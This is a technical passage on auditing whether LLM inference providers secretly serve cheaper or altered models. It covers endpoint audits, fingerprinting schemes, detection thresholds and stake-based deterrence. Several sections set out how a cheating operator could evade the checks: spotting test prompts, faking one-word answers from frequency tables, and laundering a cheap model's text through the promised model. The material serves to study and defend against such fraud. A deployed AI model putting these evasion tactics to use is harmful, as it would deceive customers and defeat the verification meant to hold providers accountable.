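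Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. Four looked like open-weight models with only seven to nine billion weights, including two that sold access to GPT-5. Two others advertised DeepSeek's reasoning model but matched the version that does not reason, which is cheaper to run, and one matched a different release of the promised DeepSeek model. These seven substitutions look like ways to save money. The remaining four are harder to explain that way, because they matched a newer or larger relative of the promised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini.

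Some of the matches may be wrong. The two endpoints whose "GPT-5" looked like a nine-billion-weight model scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, which a model that small could not plausibly do. On six test endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, LLMmap wrongly failed 3% of the honest trials and missed 5% of the substitutions, while the 2024 test missed 19%. LLMmap's error rates are too low to explain eleven failures, but the team tried only three kinds of substitution.

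An endpoint can pass the identity test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model on all three services, yet it scored about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services ran the right model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

The main audits so far are:

| Audit | Period | Comparison | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
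| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints against Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers against known models | 11 (46%) |
| *One Token Is Enough* | July 2026 | 34 pairs of providers offering the same model | 10 (29%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 28 endpoints on six platforms against reference endpoints | 7 (25%) |

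These audits don't show that a quarter to a half of providers cheat, because the auditors did not choose endpoints at random, and an endpoint can differ from the original for reasons other than cheating. The third audit also set a fairly low bar for failure: a pair failed if it was further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. One of the largest differences it reported was between GPT-4 at OpenAI and GPT-4 at Microsoft's Azure, and few people would suspect Microsoft of secretly substituting a cheaper model. Still, four teams using different methods all found many endpoints that customers could not treat as interchangeable with the original.

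All four audits covered commercial cloud companies, inference firms and resellers. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often operators in a decentralized network serve the wrong model. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) studies one such network empirically, but it examines how closely rewards follow stake and how many wallets would have to collude to take over a subnet. The Token Arena benchmark lists three decentralized providers (Phala, io.net and Akash) among its 78 endpoints, but does not report whether they serve the right model.

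The commercial figures are therefore only a rough guide to decentralized markets, where nobody knows the failure rate. Anonymous operators have less reputation to lose and often less expertise, so failures may be more common among them. But some networks re-run a share of the work and take deposits from operators who fail, which the companies in these audits did not face.

### Faults that look like cheating

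Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, give each endpoint a fidelity score. They send it 1,024 fixed prompts and compare its probabilities for each token with those of a reference endpoint:

F = 100 × (1 − KL/Z)

KL is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. Scores of 99.5 or higher count as faithful, scores from 95 up to 99.5 as "drifted", and lower scores as quantized or modified. The method works only if the service returns token probabilities.

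Among 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, the score clearly separated the 13 that ran at 16 bits, which averaged 99.7, from the six that ran at 8 bits, which averaged 92.1. The 8-bit endpoints were also less accurate, by 5.5 percentage points on a set of maths problems and 9 points on AIME. The paper presents this as detecting undisclosed quantization, but the providers had labelled the 8-bit versions themselves, with names such as "FP8" and "Turbo". A low score is evidence of cheating only if the provider had promised 16 bits.

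An endpoint can also fail an audit while running the right weights. Miao and colleagues kept the genuine model and changed only its settings. When they added an instruction to answer directly or use lower case, or made a similar change of style, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the audits. Claude passed at least 69% of audits under smaller changes, such as a neutral system prompt, while other models often failed. If the provider's promise covers the prompt template and sampler settings, as it should, such a failure may expose a real breach, though the operator may have saved nothing by it and may not know it happened.

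Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight Kimi models, found many such cases. After it released K2 Thinking, users complained that the model scored poorly on benchmarks. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant portion of the cases came from wrong decoding settings, although the company gives no exact figure. Moonshot began enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed value for another sampler setting on its own service. It then compared outside providers with its own service and found widespread differences. Moonshot's account is more believable because it described the problem as one of engineering, even though it competes with those providers and had some reason to accuse them of cheating.

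Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier is a set of six tests, each aimed at particular faults. The first checks that a service enforces the right settings, and a provider must pass it before taking the others. Two test how the service handles images. Another uses AIME problems, which make the model write very long answers and so expose key-value cache errors and quantization damage that short tests miss. The fifth checks whether the model calls tools when it should and in the right format, and the last gives it full programming tasks. The full set took about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also works with the developers of common serving software to fix faults in that software, and gives providers new models before release so that they can test their systems.

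No output test can reveal intent, because a wrong temperature, a cache bug and a secretly compressed copy of the model can all produce the same distance from the reference. A network can stop sending work to an operator whose replies are wrong without knowing the motive. Taking the operator's deposit requires more caution, because punishing every software bug as fraud would drive away honest operators along with the cheats. A sensible first response is to tell the operator which setting or test failed and repeat the test after a fix, since an honest operator has good reason to cooperate. However, a cheat can also correct the problem to pass the repeat test, then resume cheating later.

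### Operators who recognise a test

All these tests send prompts that an attentive operator could recognise. The 2024 audit sent each Wikipedia snippet ten times, and few ordinary customers ask for a random colour 50 times in a row. A cheating operator could filter out such prompts and send them to the genuine model. If tests make up 1% of its traffic, this forfeits only 1% of what it saves by cheating.

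*One Token Is Enough* argues that an auditor can reword its questions endlessly, so an operator's list of known prompts would soon be out of date, but it leaves it to future work to show that fingerprints survive rewording. It also argues that an operator who made a cheap model imitate the genuine one's answers well enough would in effect be running the genuine model. That may be true of imitation across everyday prompts, but one-word answers are easy to fake. An operator could record how often the genuine model picks each number or colour, use a small program to recognise such questions in any wording, and draw answers from a table of those frequencies.

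Factual questions are harder for an operator to spot, because auditors can generate new ones in private and many customers ask about facts. But Fang and colleagues say their method gives no guarantee against an operator who recognises every test question. The 2024 method also lets customers use their usual prompts as a test, by sending each one about ten times. Spreading the repeats over several days and accounts would make them harder to notice.

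In a decentralized network, a test might show that something is wrong without showing who is responsible. If an auditor sends 250 test requests to a commercial service, they all go to the same company, but in a network with no fixed router, such as Gonka, they might reach 250 different machines. To the customer, a network in which 15% of operators cheat looks much like a single provider that cheats on 15% of requests. To test one operator, the auditor needs a way to send it many requests without letting it detect that it has been singled out.

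Finally, every comparison needs a trusted reference. For closed models, the reference is the developer's own service, which the developer can change without notice. For open-weight models, anyone can in principle run the published weights, which costs a few dollars an hour if the model fits on one H100. The largest models need whole servers, so most customers have to rely on someone else's copy. *Token Arena* used the chip company Cerebras's 16-bit endpoint as its reference for gpt-oss-120B. If that endpoint had a fault, honest providers would have lost points because their outputs differed from the reference.

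Outside testing requires trusting whoever runs the reference model instead of the operator. In a network whose checkers already run the promised model, they could learn much more than they do by comparing only the text. If the network also requires operators to return some of the model's internal values, a checker can test a single ordinary reply, without special prompts that might alert the operator to the test.

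## Evidence that a checker can recompute

A checker who holds the promised model's weights can run a customer's request again, but because of numerical noise even an honest operator's text may not match. The noise starts with rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits for each value, so the order of additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example with three numbers:

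(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, so it disappears before the subtraction.

A model computes each internal value by adding up thousands of products, and the way the chip splits these sums can depend on the batch size. The same machine can therefore give the same prompt slightly different scores depending on how busy it is. Different chips and serving software add more variation.

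*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batch size changes a token under greedy decoding. It compared ordinary runs at several batch sizes with a reference run whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, and counted tokens only up to the first difference, after which the two texts usually diverge. Across five open-weight models and three sets of maths and programming problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of maths problems was 0.48%. If changes were independent, an honest 500-token reply at that rate would match the reference with probability 0.9952⁵⁰⁰, or about 9%.

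Flips happen mostly where two tokens are nearly tied. For the ordinary Llama and Qwen models, the other run's token was always among the top three candidates. But for a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's output, about a tenth of the flips involved a token outside the top 50. A checker who assumes that honest runs disagree only where tokens are nearly tied would sometimes be wrong about such a model.

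Software can force a fixed order of additions, but doing so more than doubled the running time in these tests. Most proposals leave the noise in place and aim for evidence that can be checked despite it.

### One pass over the finished text

An operator needs about 500 passes through the model to generate a 500-token reply. A checker already has the reply, so it can feed in the whole text and get the model's scores at every position in a single pass.

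This also solves the problem of diverging texts. The checker's model computes each position from the operator's earlier tokens rather than its own, so a flip at the tenth token does not spoil the comparison at the eleventh. The noise also doesn't seem to build up over a long reply. Chu and colleagues tracked the key-value cache and found that its error stayed flat until the first flip, when it jumped about 41-fold for the keys in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

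Estimates of the saving differ widely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. The first figure probably compares the time taken for particular batches, and the second probably compares how much work a busy server completes. The second is safer for budgeting. At that rate, checking every reply would add 20% to 33% to the network's computing costs, and checking one in 20 would add 1% to 1.7%.

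Song points out that the checker needs the model's weights, the readable text of the request and, for some tests, the random seed the operator used. An open-weight market can supply all three, but this exposes the customer's prompt to a second stranger. The checker must also do the work honestly, which *VeriLLM* tries to ensure by making checking jobs look the same as ordinary ones.

### Fingerprints of internal values

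*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint developed at Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on other people's GPUs. The fingerprint uses the numbers from the model's last layer, just before they are converted into token scores. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers per token, so 32 tokens give 131,072 numbers, or about 262 kilobytes.

The operator keeps only the 128 numbers furthest from zero, along with their positions, since rounding is least likely to push these off the list. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, so that evaluating it at a position gives the number there. Just as two points determine a straight line, which has two coefficients, 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and the arithmetic needs one more two-byte number, so the fingerprint takes 258 bytes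 per 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token.

The checker runs the same text, finds its own 128 largest values and evaluates the operator's polynomial at their positions. The polynomial returns nearly the same value as the checker's at positions that were also among the operator's largest, and an arbitrary number at the rest.

Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits on a scale of 128 steps. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents match, the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

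Ong and colleagues report that these thresholds separated every honest run from every run with a different model, an altered prompt or lower precision, across several kinds of GPU. However, the margin was small for 8-bit weights, and they did not test a compressed key-value cache. Karvonen and colleagues say that one set of thresholds for all models fails to detect quantization. Their experiments suggest that the problem is the thresholds, not the fingerprint, because TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens once they had fitted a threshold to each model.

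TOPLOC is fast enough for practical use. Jaghouar and colleagues used it when training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on practice answers generated on strangers' GPUs, and creating the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Prime Intellect has since moved to a second version of TOPLOC for another project that anyone can join.

Activation-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the same internal values with a random projection instead. The operator and checker use a shared random number to build the same projection matrix, which reduces thousands of values to perhaps eight or 32. The operator sends the reduced values, and the checker computes its own and measures the straight-line distance between the two sets. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large difference between the full sets of values will normally remain large after compression.

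To test both their methods, Karvonen and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with each of three models. The reference was a 16-bit model on an H200 GPU. They also tested setups an honest provider might use, such as older A100 cards, a model split across four cards or different serving software. The simulated faults included 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and the wrong random seed.

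The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a faulty sample looks more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 using two tokens. It needed about 16 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache with similar accuracy. At low false alarm rates, the method was no better than guessing at detecting the wrong temperature or seed, because these affect which token the sampler picks but not the model's computation.

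A compressed cache is difficult to detect because its rounding errors are small. When the operator and the checker both used H200s, Activation-DiFR still reached an AUC of 0.999 for Llama 3.1 8B with about 0.3 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.6 bytes. When the operator ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the checker used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach the same AUC, and TOPLOC needed 32.

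### Comparing output probabilities

Inference.net, which has run a network of up to 10,000 GPUs ranging from laptop cards to data-centre hardware, uses the model's output probabilities as its fingerprint. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025), a post on the company's site, explains the method. For each generated token, the operator returns the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, typically 20, rounded to three decimal places. These take 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression, about three times as much as TOPLOC, but common serving software already produces them, so operators don't need to modify it.

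The checker picks ten random positions in the reply and recomputes the probabilities there. At each position it keeps only the candidates that appear in both its own list and the operator's. It then pools the log-probabilities from all ten positions into one set for the operator and one for itself, and compares the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves. For example, if 30% of the operator's values lie below −3 and 34% of the checker's do, the gap at that point is 0.04. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value, and the operator passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

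Honest operators can pass that threshold because LOGIC compares two sets of numbers for the same tokens at the same positions. An honest operator's numbers nearly coincide with the checker's, so the p-value is close to 1. If the two sets were independent samples from the same source, p-values would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and 95% of honest operators would fail. The p-value here is a similarity score, so a network using it would have to measure the false alarm rate separately.

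Inference.net tested LOGIC with 10,000 prompts and a three-billion-weight Llama model, this time with ten candidates per token and 40 sampled positions. Honest operators on an H100 and on a consumer RTX 4090 scored above 0.999. An 8-bit copy scored about 0.15, and a one-billion-weight Llama scored about 0.006. The company reports that the test completely separated honest from dishonest operators, but the result covers only these two cheats and one small model. Singh expects that compressed caches and other forms of quantization may need different thresholds.

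### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

The other method from Karvonen and colleagues, Token-DiFR, needs no fingerprint. It removes the randomness from sampling, so a checker can use the reply itself as evidence.

Computers generate pseudorandom numbers from a starting value called a seed, so two computers with the same seed and software get the same numbers. Many serving programs choose a token by drawing a random number g(i) for each candidate i, multiplying it by the temperature T, adding the result to the model's score z(i), and picking the candidate with the highest total. If the draws follow a Gumbel distribution, the program chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it at that temperature.

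A checker who knows the seed can repeat the draws. It runs the finished text through the model, finds the token v that should have won at each position, and compares its total with that of the operator's token c:

gap = [z(v) + T·g(v)] − [z(c) + T·g(c)]

Suppose T is 1 and the checker's totals are 2.4 for "blue", 2.3 for "red" and −0.8 for "green". If the operator returned "blue", the gap is zero. "Red" gives a gap of 0.1, which numerical noise could explain. "Green" gives a gap of 3.2, which is much harder to explain by noise. The checker caps extreme gaps so that one odd token cannot determine the result. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs.

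Honest operators and the checker usually picked the same token more than 98% of the time. But a 4-bit copy also agreed with the checker on 92% or 93% of tokens, so a short sample may contain hardly any evidence. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.999 after 300 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit cache took far more text. With 1,000 tokens the AUC was 0.98, but it fell to 0.72 when Karvonen and colleagues counted only false alarm rates below 1%. With 10,000 tokens it was 1.00 on both measures.

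The average gap did not reveal the temperature change on this model, even after 10,000 tokens. A comparison of the chosen tokens' probabilities that didn't use the seed detected it. The average gap also missed a simulated bug that occasionally picked one of the top two tokens at random, but a score that counted only the largest gaps detected the bug. *IMMACULATE* (2026) extends this idea by using the whole distribution of differences as evidence instead of one average.

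The seed must be fixed before the operator starts, for example in the job envelope that Lin and Zhang propose. Otherwise the operator could try several seeds and keep the one that suited it. The operator must also use the same sampling procedure as the checker.

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so anyone can use the method on a public service by setting the temperature to zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow was close to the 8-bit model it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could pass such tests by serving the right model only when customers set the temperature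 to zero.

### Choosing a threshold

Each of these methods produces a number that the checker compares with a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more cheats but also wrongly flags more honest operators. Karvonen and colleagues published enough raw data to work through an example.

The sampler could choose only from the 50 most likely tokens, and among those only from the ones making up the top 95% of probability. A token is forbidden if it falls outside this set when the checker recomputes the probabilities. Honest operators occasionally produce one because noise can move a borderline token outside the set. With Llama 3.1 8B, up to 0.05% of honest tokens were forbidden, compared with 0.29% with an 8-bit cache and 0.92% with 4-bit weights. A 1,000-token sample would therefore contain on average up to 0.5 forbidden tokens from an honest operator, 2.9 with the 8-bit cache and 9.2 with 4-bit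 weights.

If forbidden tokens occur independently, the chance of seeing exactly n of them when the average is λ is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!, which is the Poisson distribution. Adding up these chances gives the results for different thresholds:

| Flag the operator at | False alarm rate | Detects 4-bit weights | Detects 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 forbidden tokens | 9.0% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 99.5% | 55% |
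| 4 | 0.18% | 98% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 95% | 17% |

A market that only needs to detect 4-bit weights could set the threshold at five and almost never flag an honest operator. No threshold in the table works well enough for detecting a compressed cache. A threshold of two would catch most cases, but each check would wrongly flag one in eleven honest operators.

Checking more text improves both rates. With 5,000 tokens and a threshold of nine, the test detects the compressed cache 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 0.11% of checks of honest work. Some honest providers would still be flagged, so a second check would be sensible before a network takes anyone's stake.

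The right threshold also depends on the model, the hardware and the serving software. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest operators using A100s produced forbidden tokens about 0.12% of the time, and one using HuggingFace's serving software did so 0.24% of the time. The threshold of nine in 5,000, which worked well for Llama, would flag 15% of checks on the A100s and 84% on the HuggingFace software. Repeating the check would not clear these operators, because their hardware or software would keep producing forbidden tokens at a similar rate.

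Averaging the gaps under a shared seed has the same problem. The honest HuggingFace operator had an average gap of 0.06 on this model, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues left this operator out of their main comparison because they judged its differences too large to count as noise. This exclusion improves the reported results, but a network can reasonably do the same if it tells operators in advance which software to use.

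A network could instead set a separate threshold for each type of card, but operators report their own hardware, so a cheat would have reason to claim the noisiest card. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of running one reference system with an 8-bit cache and using the resulting difference as the maximum the network will tolerate. This threshold would not catch compressed caches, so the network should tell customers that operators may use them.

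### When a cheap model writes the text

A matching fingerprint shows that someone ran the promised model over the reply, but not that the promised model wrote it. An operator can therefore pass the check by generating the reply with another model and then running the promised model over the finished text, which Song calls laundering. The internal values or probabilities from that run are genuine, so they will match the checker's. Karvonen and colleagues call this kind of evidence proof of "reconstructability" and distinguish it from proof of who generated the text.

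They also argue that the cheat gains little, because the operator still has to run the promised model and keep it in memory. The operator does need that memory, but can still save computation because, by their own estimate, processing finished text is three to five times as efficient as generating it. In the earlier H100 example, the 16-bit model cost 14.3 cents per million tokens and the 8-bit copy 8.2 cents. Running the finished text through the 16-bit model would add about 2.9 to 4.8 cents, reducing the saving from 43% to between 9% and 23%. For an operator who replaces a 70-billion-weight model with an eight-billion-weight one, the saving would fall from 89% to between 55% and 69%.

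The operator would save even more if it could wait until the checker had chosen which replies to test and run the promised model only on those. Networks can prevent this by collecting a fingerprint of every reply, or a digest of the fingerprint, before the checker chooses. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the provider must commit to a record of the model's internal features before the checker asks its question. This added about 3% to the running time in the one deployment the paper measured. Committing first forces the operator to run the promised model on every reply, but the operator can still use a cheaper model to write the replies.

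TOPLOC alone does not detect this cheat, so Jaghouar and colleagues added a check on the probability that the promised model gives to each token in the reply. When the promised model wrote the reply, most of these probabilities are close to 1 and the rest tail off towards 0. When a smaller model wrote it, the tokens that the promised model would rarely choose form a second peak near 0.

Checkers also look at how the reply ends, since an operator can save work by stopping early. A reply must either reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the promised model gave a probability above 0.1.

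The second peak should be clear when a much smaller model writes the text, but a compressed copy of the promised model produces few tokens to which the original would give a low probability. An operator can also make a cheap model's tokens look more likely by lowering its temperature. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues did this with a 4-bit copy until the average probability of its tokens roughly matched the reference. A detector based on that average then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still worked.

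LOGIC samples positions in the generated reply, but this protects against this kind of cheating less well than Singh says. It catches an operator who sends the cheap model's own probabilities, but one who runs the finished text through the promised model can send the right probabilities and pass. TOPLOC covers the reply as well, since Jaghouar and colleagues describe operators committing to internal values throughout the generated text. This weakens Singh's claim that TOPLOC fails to resist the cheating because it checks only how the operator processed the prompt. Adding the check for a second peak would help LOGIC as much as it helps TOPLOC, and the checker has already computed some of the probabilities that check needs.

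Token-DiFR counters this best because it checks the tokens themselves. Running the promised model over the text afterwards does not change which tokens the cheap model chose, so the detection rates above for 4-bit weights apply whether or not the operator adds a genuine fingerprint. The operator could use the extra pass to find each token that breaks the rule, replace it and continue from there. If it corrected every such token, the customer would receive the reply that the promised model should have written, and the cheap model would only have sped up the work. If it corrected only the worst ones, it might stay below the threshold, and nobody appears to have measured how much that would save.

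Honest operators who use speculative decoding could fail the same test, because that technique draws its random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues propose that these operators record whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement, or a bonus token that the large model added after accepting the whole draft. The checker would then run both the small and the large model and apply the rule for each token's type. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested this, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check.

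## Setting the audit rate and the stake

Checking every reply would add 20% to 33% to a network's computing costs, so most designs check a small random share and make the penalties large enough to deter cheating on the rest. Hyperbolic (2024), a company that sells access to GPUs, compares this to ticket inspections on Zurich's buses. A ticket costs 2.80 francs, and a passenger caught without one pays 102.80. If inspectors check one journey in ten, a fare dodger pays an average of 10.28 francs per journey. Even if they check only 3% of journeys, the average is about 3.08 francs, which is still more than the price of a ticket.

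Checkers in an inference market sometimes miss cheating or flag honest work as cheating, so the calculation of the audit rate and the stake has to include both kinds of error.

### The deterrence condition

Let R be the fee for a request, s the amount an operator saves by cheating on it, q the audit rate, d the detection rate and S the stake that the network slashes when a check exposes a cheat. A cheating operator always gains s. With probability qd, it loses both the fee and the stake. Cheating therefore loses money on average when

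qd(R + S) > s

Suppose the fee is $0.010, cheating saves $0.004 and a check exposes 80% of cheats. At an audit rate of 1%, qd is 0.008, so R + S must exceed $0.50 and the stake must exceed $0.49 for each request at risk. The stake can be much smaller if the network checks more often:

| Audit rate | Minimum stake per request at risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4.99 |
| 1% | $0.49 |
| 5% | $0.09 |
| More than 50% | None, because losing the fee is enough |

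Combining large stakes with rare checks seems cheapest, because locking up a deposit costs an honest operator only the return it could have earned elsewhere. However, large stakes exclude people with one GPU and no savings, and they increase how much an honest operator loses to a false alarm.

The saving s should include the profit from any extra business that cheating makes possible. In the earlier H100 example, the 8-bit copy cut costs by 6.1 cents per million tokens, but a provider with plenty of customers made 8.5 cents per million in extra profit, or 43% of the 20-cent price.

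Subtle cheats are harder to detect but usually save less, so they don't necessarily require a larger stake. The stake needed depends on s/d, the saving per request divided by the probability that a check detects the cheat. Suppose 4-bit weights save $0.004 per request and a compressed cache saves $0.0005. If a check that flags five forbidden tokens in 1,000 detects the weights 95% of the time and the cache 17% of the time, s/d is about $0.0042 for the weights and $0.0029 for the cache, so a stake that deters using the 4-bit weights also deters compressing the cache.

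The condition assumes that the operator could do the work honestly. An operator whose GPU is too small for the promised model can only cheat or stay out of the market, so the penalty has to offset the entire profit from cheating. If running the cheap model costs $0.004 per request, that profit is $0.006, and the minimum stake at a 1% audit rate rises from $0.49 to $0.74.

### False alarms and colluding checkers

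Let f be the false alarm rate. An honest operator now loses qf(R + S) per request on average, which reduces the advantage of being honest. If a fraction r of checkers are in league with the operator and never report it, the condition becomes

q(1 − r)(d − f)(R + S) > s

At a 1% audit rate, a false alarm rate of 1.4% and collusion by a tenth of checkers raise the minimum stake only from $0.49 to $0.56. If half the checkers collude, the minimum stake is about $1.01.

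False alarms matter more for honest operators' income. When the stake is just large enough to deter cheating and no checkers collude, an honest operator loses an average of sf/(d − f) per request to false alarms. This is 0.7% of the fee at a false alarm rate of 1.4%, and about 5% of the fee at a rate of 9%. At the higher rate, an honest operator who makes a profit of $0.002 per request would lose a quarter of it.

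The audit rate does not appear in that expression, so a network that audits less often and raises the stake to compensate takes the same amount from honest operators on average, but in rarer, larger losses. Someone with one gaming PC may find a small chance of losing a month's earnings harder to accept than frequent small losses.

### When withheld pay is enough

In practice, a network cannot take more than an operator has left with it. Suppose it holds back all pay until the end of an epoch. If checks expose any cheating, the operator loses the epoch's pay and a fixed deposit S, however many cheats they found. An operator who serves N requests and cheats on n of them is deterred when

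[1 − (1 − qd)^n] × (NR + S) > ns

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one check exposes a cheat. Cheating on every request is the hardest case to deter, because the saving rises in proportion to n while the chance of exposure levels off. Setting n = N and S = 0 gives the condition for withheld pay to work without a deposit:

1 − (1 − qd)^N > s/R

The chance of exposure during the epoch must exceed the share of the fee that cheating saves, which is 40% in the example. At a 1% audit rate, this takes 64 requests per epoch, and at 5% it takes 13. At a 1% audit rate, the figures for an operator who cheats on everything are:

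| Requests per epoch | Chance of exposure | Expected loss of pay | Saving | Deposit still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.42 |
| 30 | 21% | $0.06 | $0.12 | $0.26 |
| 64 | 40% | $0.257 | $0.256 | None |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | $10.00 | $4.00 | None |

Busy operators therefore need little or no deposit, while those who serve only a few requests a day need a deposit, a higher audit rate or a longer wait for payment. An operator who cannot run the promised model at all is again harder to deter, and doing so takes about 115 requests per epoch instead of 64.

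Withheld pay works especially well against occasional cheating, because each dishonest response also puts the pay for honest work at risk. An operator who cheats on 50 of 1,000 requests saves $0.20 but has a 33% chance of losing $10. TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes the same effect in a network that pays for solutions to computational problems. If half the solutions in a batch are fake, three random samples expose the fraud 87.5% of the time, in which case the work on the genuine half is wasted.

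False alarms also become more costly. With 1,000 requests, a 1% audit rate and a 1.4% false alarm rate, an honest operator has a 13% chance of losing the whole epoch's pay. Requiring two failed checks before any penalty reduces that chance to 0.9%, if false alarms are independent. An operator that cheats on everything still loses its pay 99.7% of the time. One that cheats on 5% of requests would lose an extra $0.91 on average to save $0.20. But requiring a second failed check does not help an honest operator whose hardware or software always produces unusual noise.

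Just after an epoch's payout, an operator has little pending pay to lose, so one who plans to leave could cheat on a few requests and disappear. BeeNet's seven-day confirmation window avoids this because an established operator always has about a week's earnings pending. The network should also suspend an operator as soon as it decides to confiscate its pending pay, since an operator with no pending pay left to lose has no reason to stop cheating.

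The fixed deposit also has to match the size of the jobs. Pocket Network's *Probabilistic Proofs (Shannon)* models operators who claim rewards for work they may not have done. Its protocol requires proof for every claim above a certain size and for a random share of smaller ones, so the threshold limits how much an operator can gain from an unchecked claim. An inference network could similarly check all very long jobs.

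### Proof of Sampling

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) apply game theory to random checks. They aim to make honesty by everyone the unique Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices in which no participant could earn more by changing just its own behaviour. The formulas and figures here come from the May 2024 version, which they revised in May 2025.

The protocol first picks a random operator, called the asserter, to compute a result. With probability q, it then has n randomly chosen validators compute the same result independently. If all the results match, the network accepts them and pays everyone. If they differ, an arbitration process decides who was honest. Honest participants receive their rewards, and each dishonest one loses S. If there is no check, the network pays the asserter at once.

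The version for AI inference, called spML, uses one checker. The customer sends a signed prompt to a random server A, which returns the answer with a signed digest. If the protocol orders a check, the customer sends the same prompt to a random server B and compares the digests. Server A doesn't know in advance whether it will be checked or by which server. Hyperbolic's *spML Breakdown* (2024) points out that B cannot copy A's answer because B never sees it.

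If the digests match, the customer gets a discount. If they differ, the customer publishes them, and the servers publish the prompts they received so that a customer can't frame a server by sending each one a different prompt. All nodes then vote, and two-thirds of them must agree to reach a decision. A server found dishonest loses S. An honest customer gets its fee back, plus compensation that includes a third of S.

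In spML, the operator and checker each earn R, and C is the cost of running the model. Zhang and Wang assume that a dishonest operator does no work and so saves all of C. If r is the share of nodes that the operator controls, its payoffs are:

| | No check | Independent checker | Checker controlled by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 − q | q(1 − r) | qr |
| Honest work | R − C | R − C | 2R − C |
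| Fraud | R | −S | 2R |

Fraud earns C more than honest work unless an independent checker appears, in which case it earns R + S − C less. Weighting these differences by their probabilities gives Zhang and Wang's condition for honesty:

q > C / [(1 − r)(R + S)]

This is the deterrence condition with a saving of C, perfect detection and no false alarms. Whatever the operator does, an independent checker earns R − C for honest work and loses S for dishonest work, so the model predicts that checkers will be honest too, though real checkers may still be tempted to skip the work.

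With several checkers, a fraud stays hidden only if the operator controls all of them, which happens with probability rⁿ. Zhang and Wang's general condition also separates the operator's reward R_A from the checkers' total reward R_V. It uses U₁ for the most that an operator can gain from an unchecked fraud, and U₂ for the most it can gain when it controls every checker. The operator has no reason to cheat if

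R_A + qS − (1 − q)U₁ − C > q·rⁿ(U₂ + S − R_V)

For spML, they set U₁ to R and U₂ to 2R, which assumes that the operator gains nothing outside the market.

In the paper's numerical example, the fee is 1.2 times the computing cost, the penalty is 150 times that cost, and the operator controls 10% of the nodes. The condition requires an audit rate of 1/(0.9 × 151.2), or 0.735%. Each check repeats the whole computation, so the computing overhead is also 0.735%.

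Zhang and Wang compare Proof of Sampling with an optimistic system, where results stand unless a volunteer challenges them and volunteers earn money only by finding fraud. Checking 0.66% of requests would deter operators from cheating, but volunteers would stop checking if there were no fraud to find. In their model, if exposing a fraud earns a volunteer 100 times the computing cost, 0.98% of requests will return fraudulent results that go undetected. A customer who makes 50 requests a day would receive such a result about every two days. Proof of Sampling avoids this by setting the audit rate in advance, so checks continue even when everyone is honest.

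### Testing the assumptions

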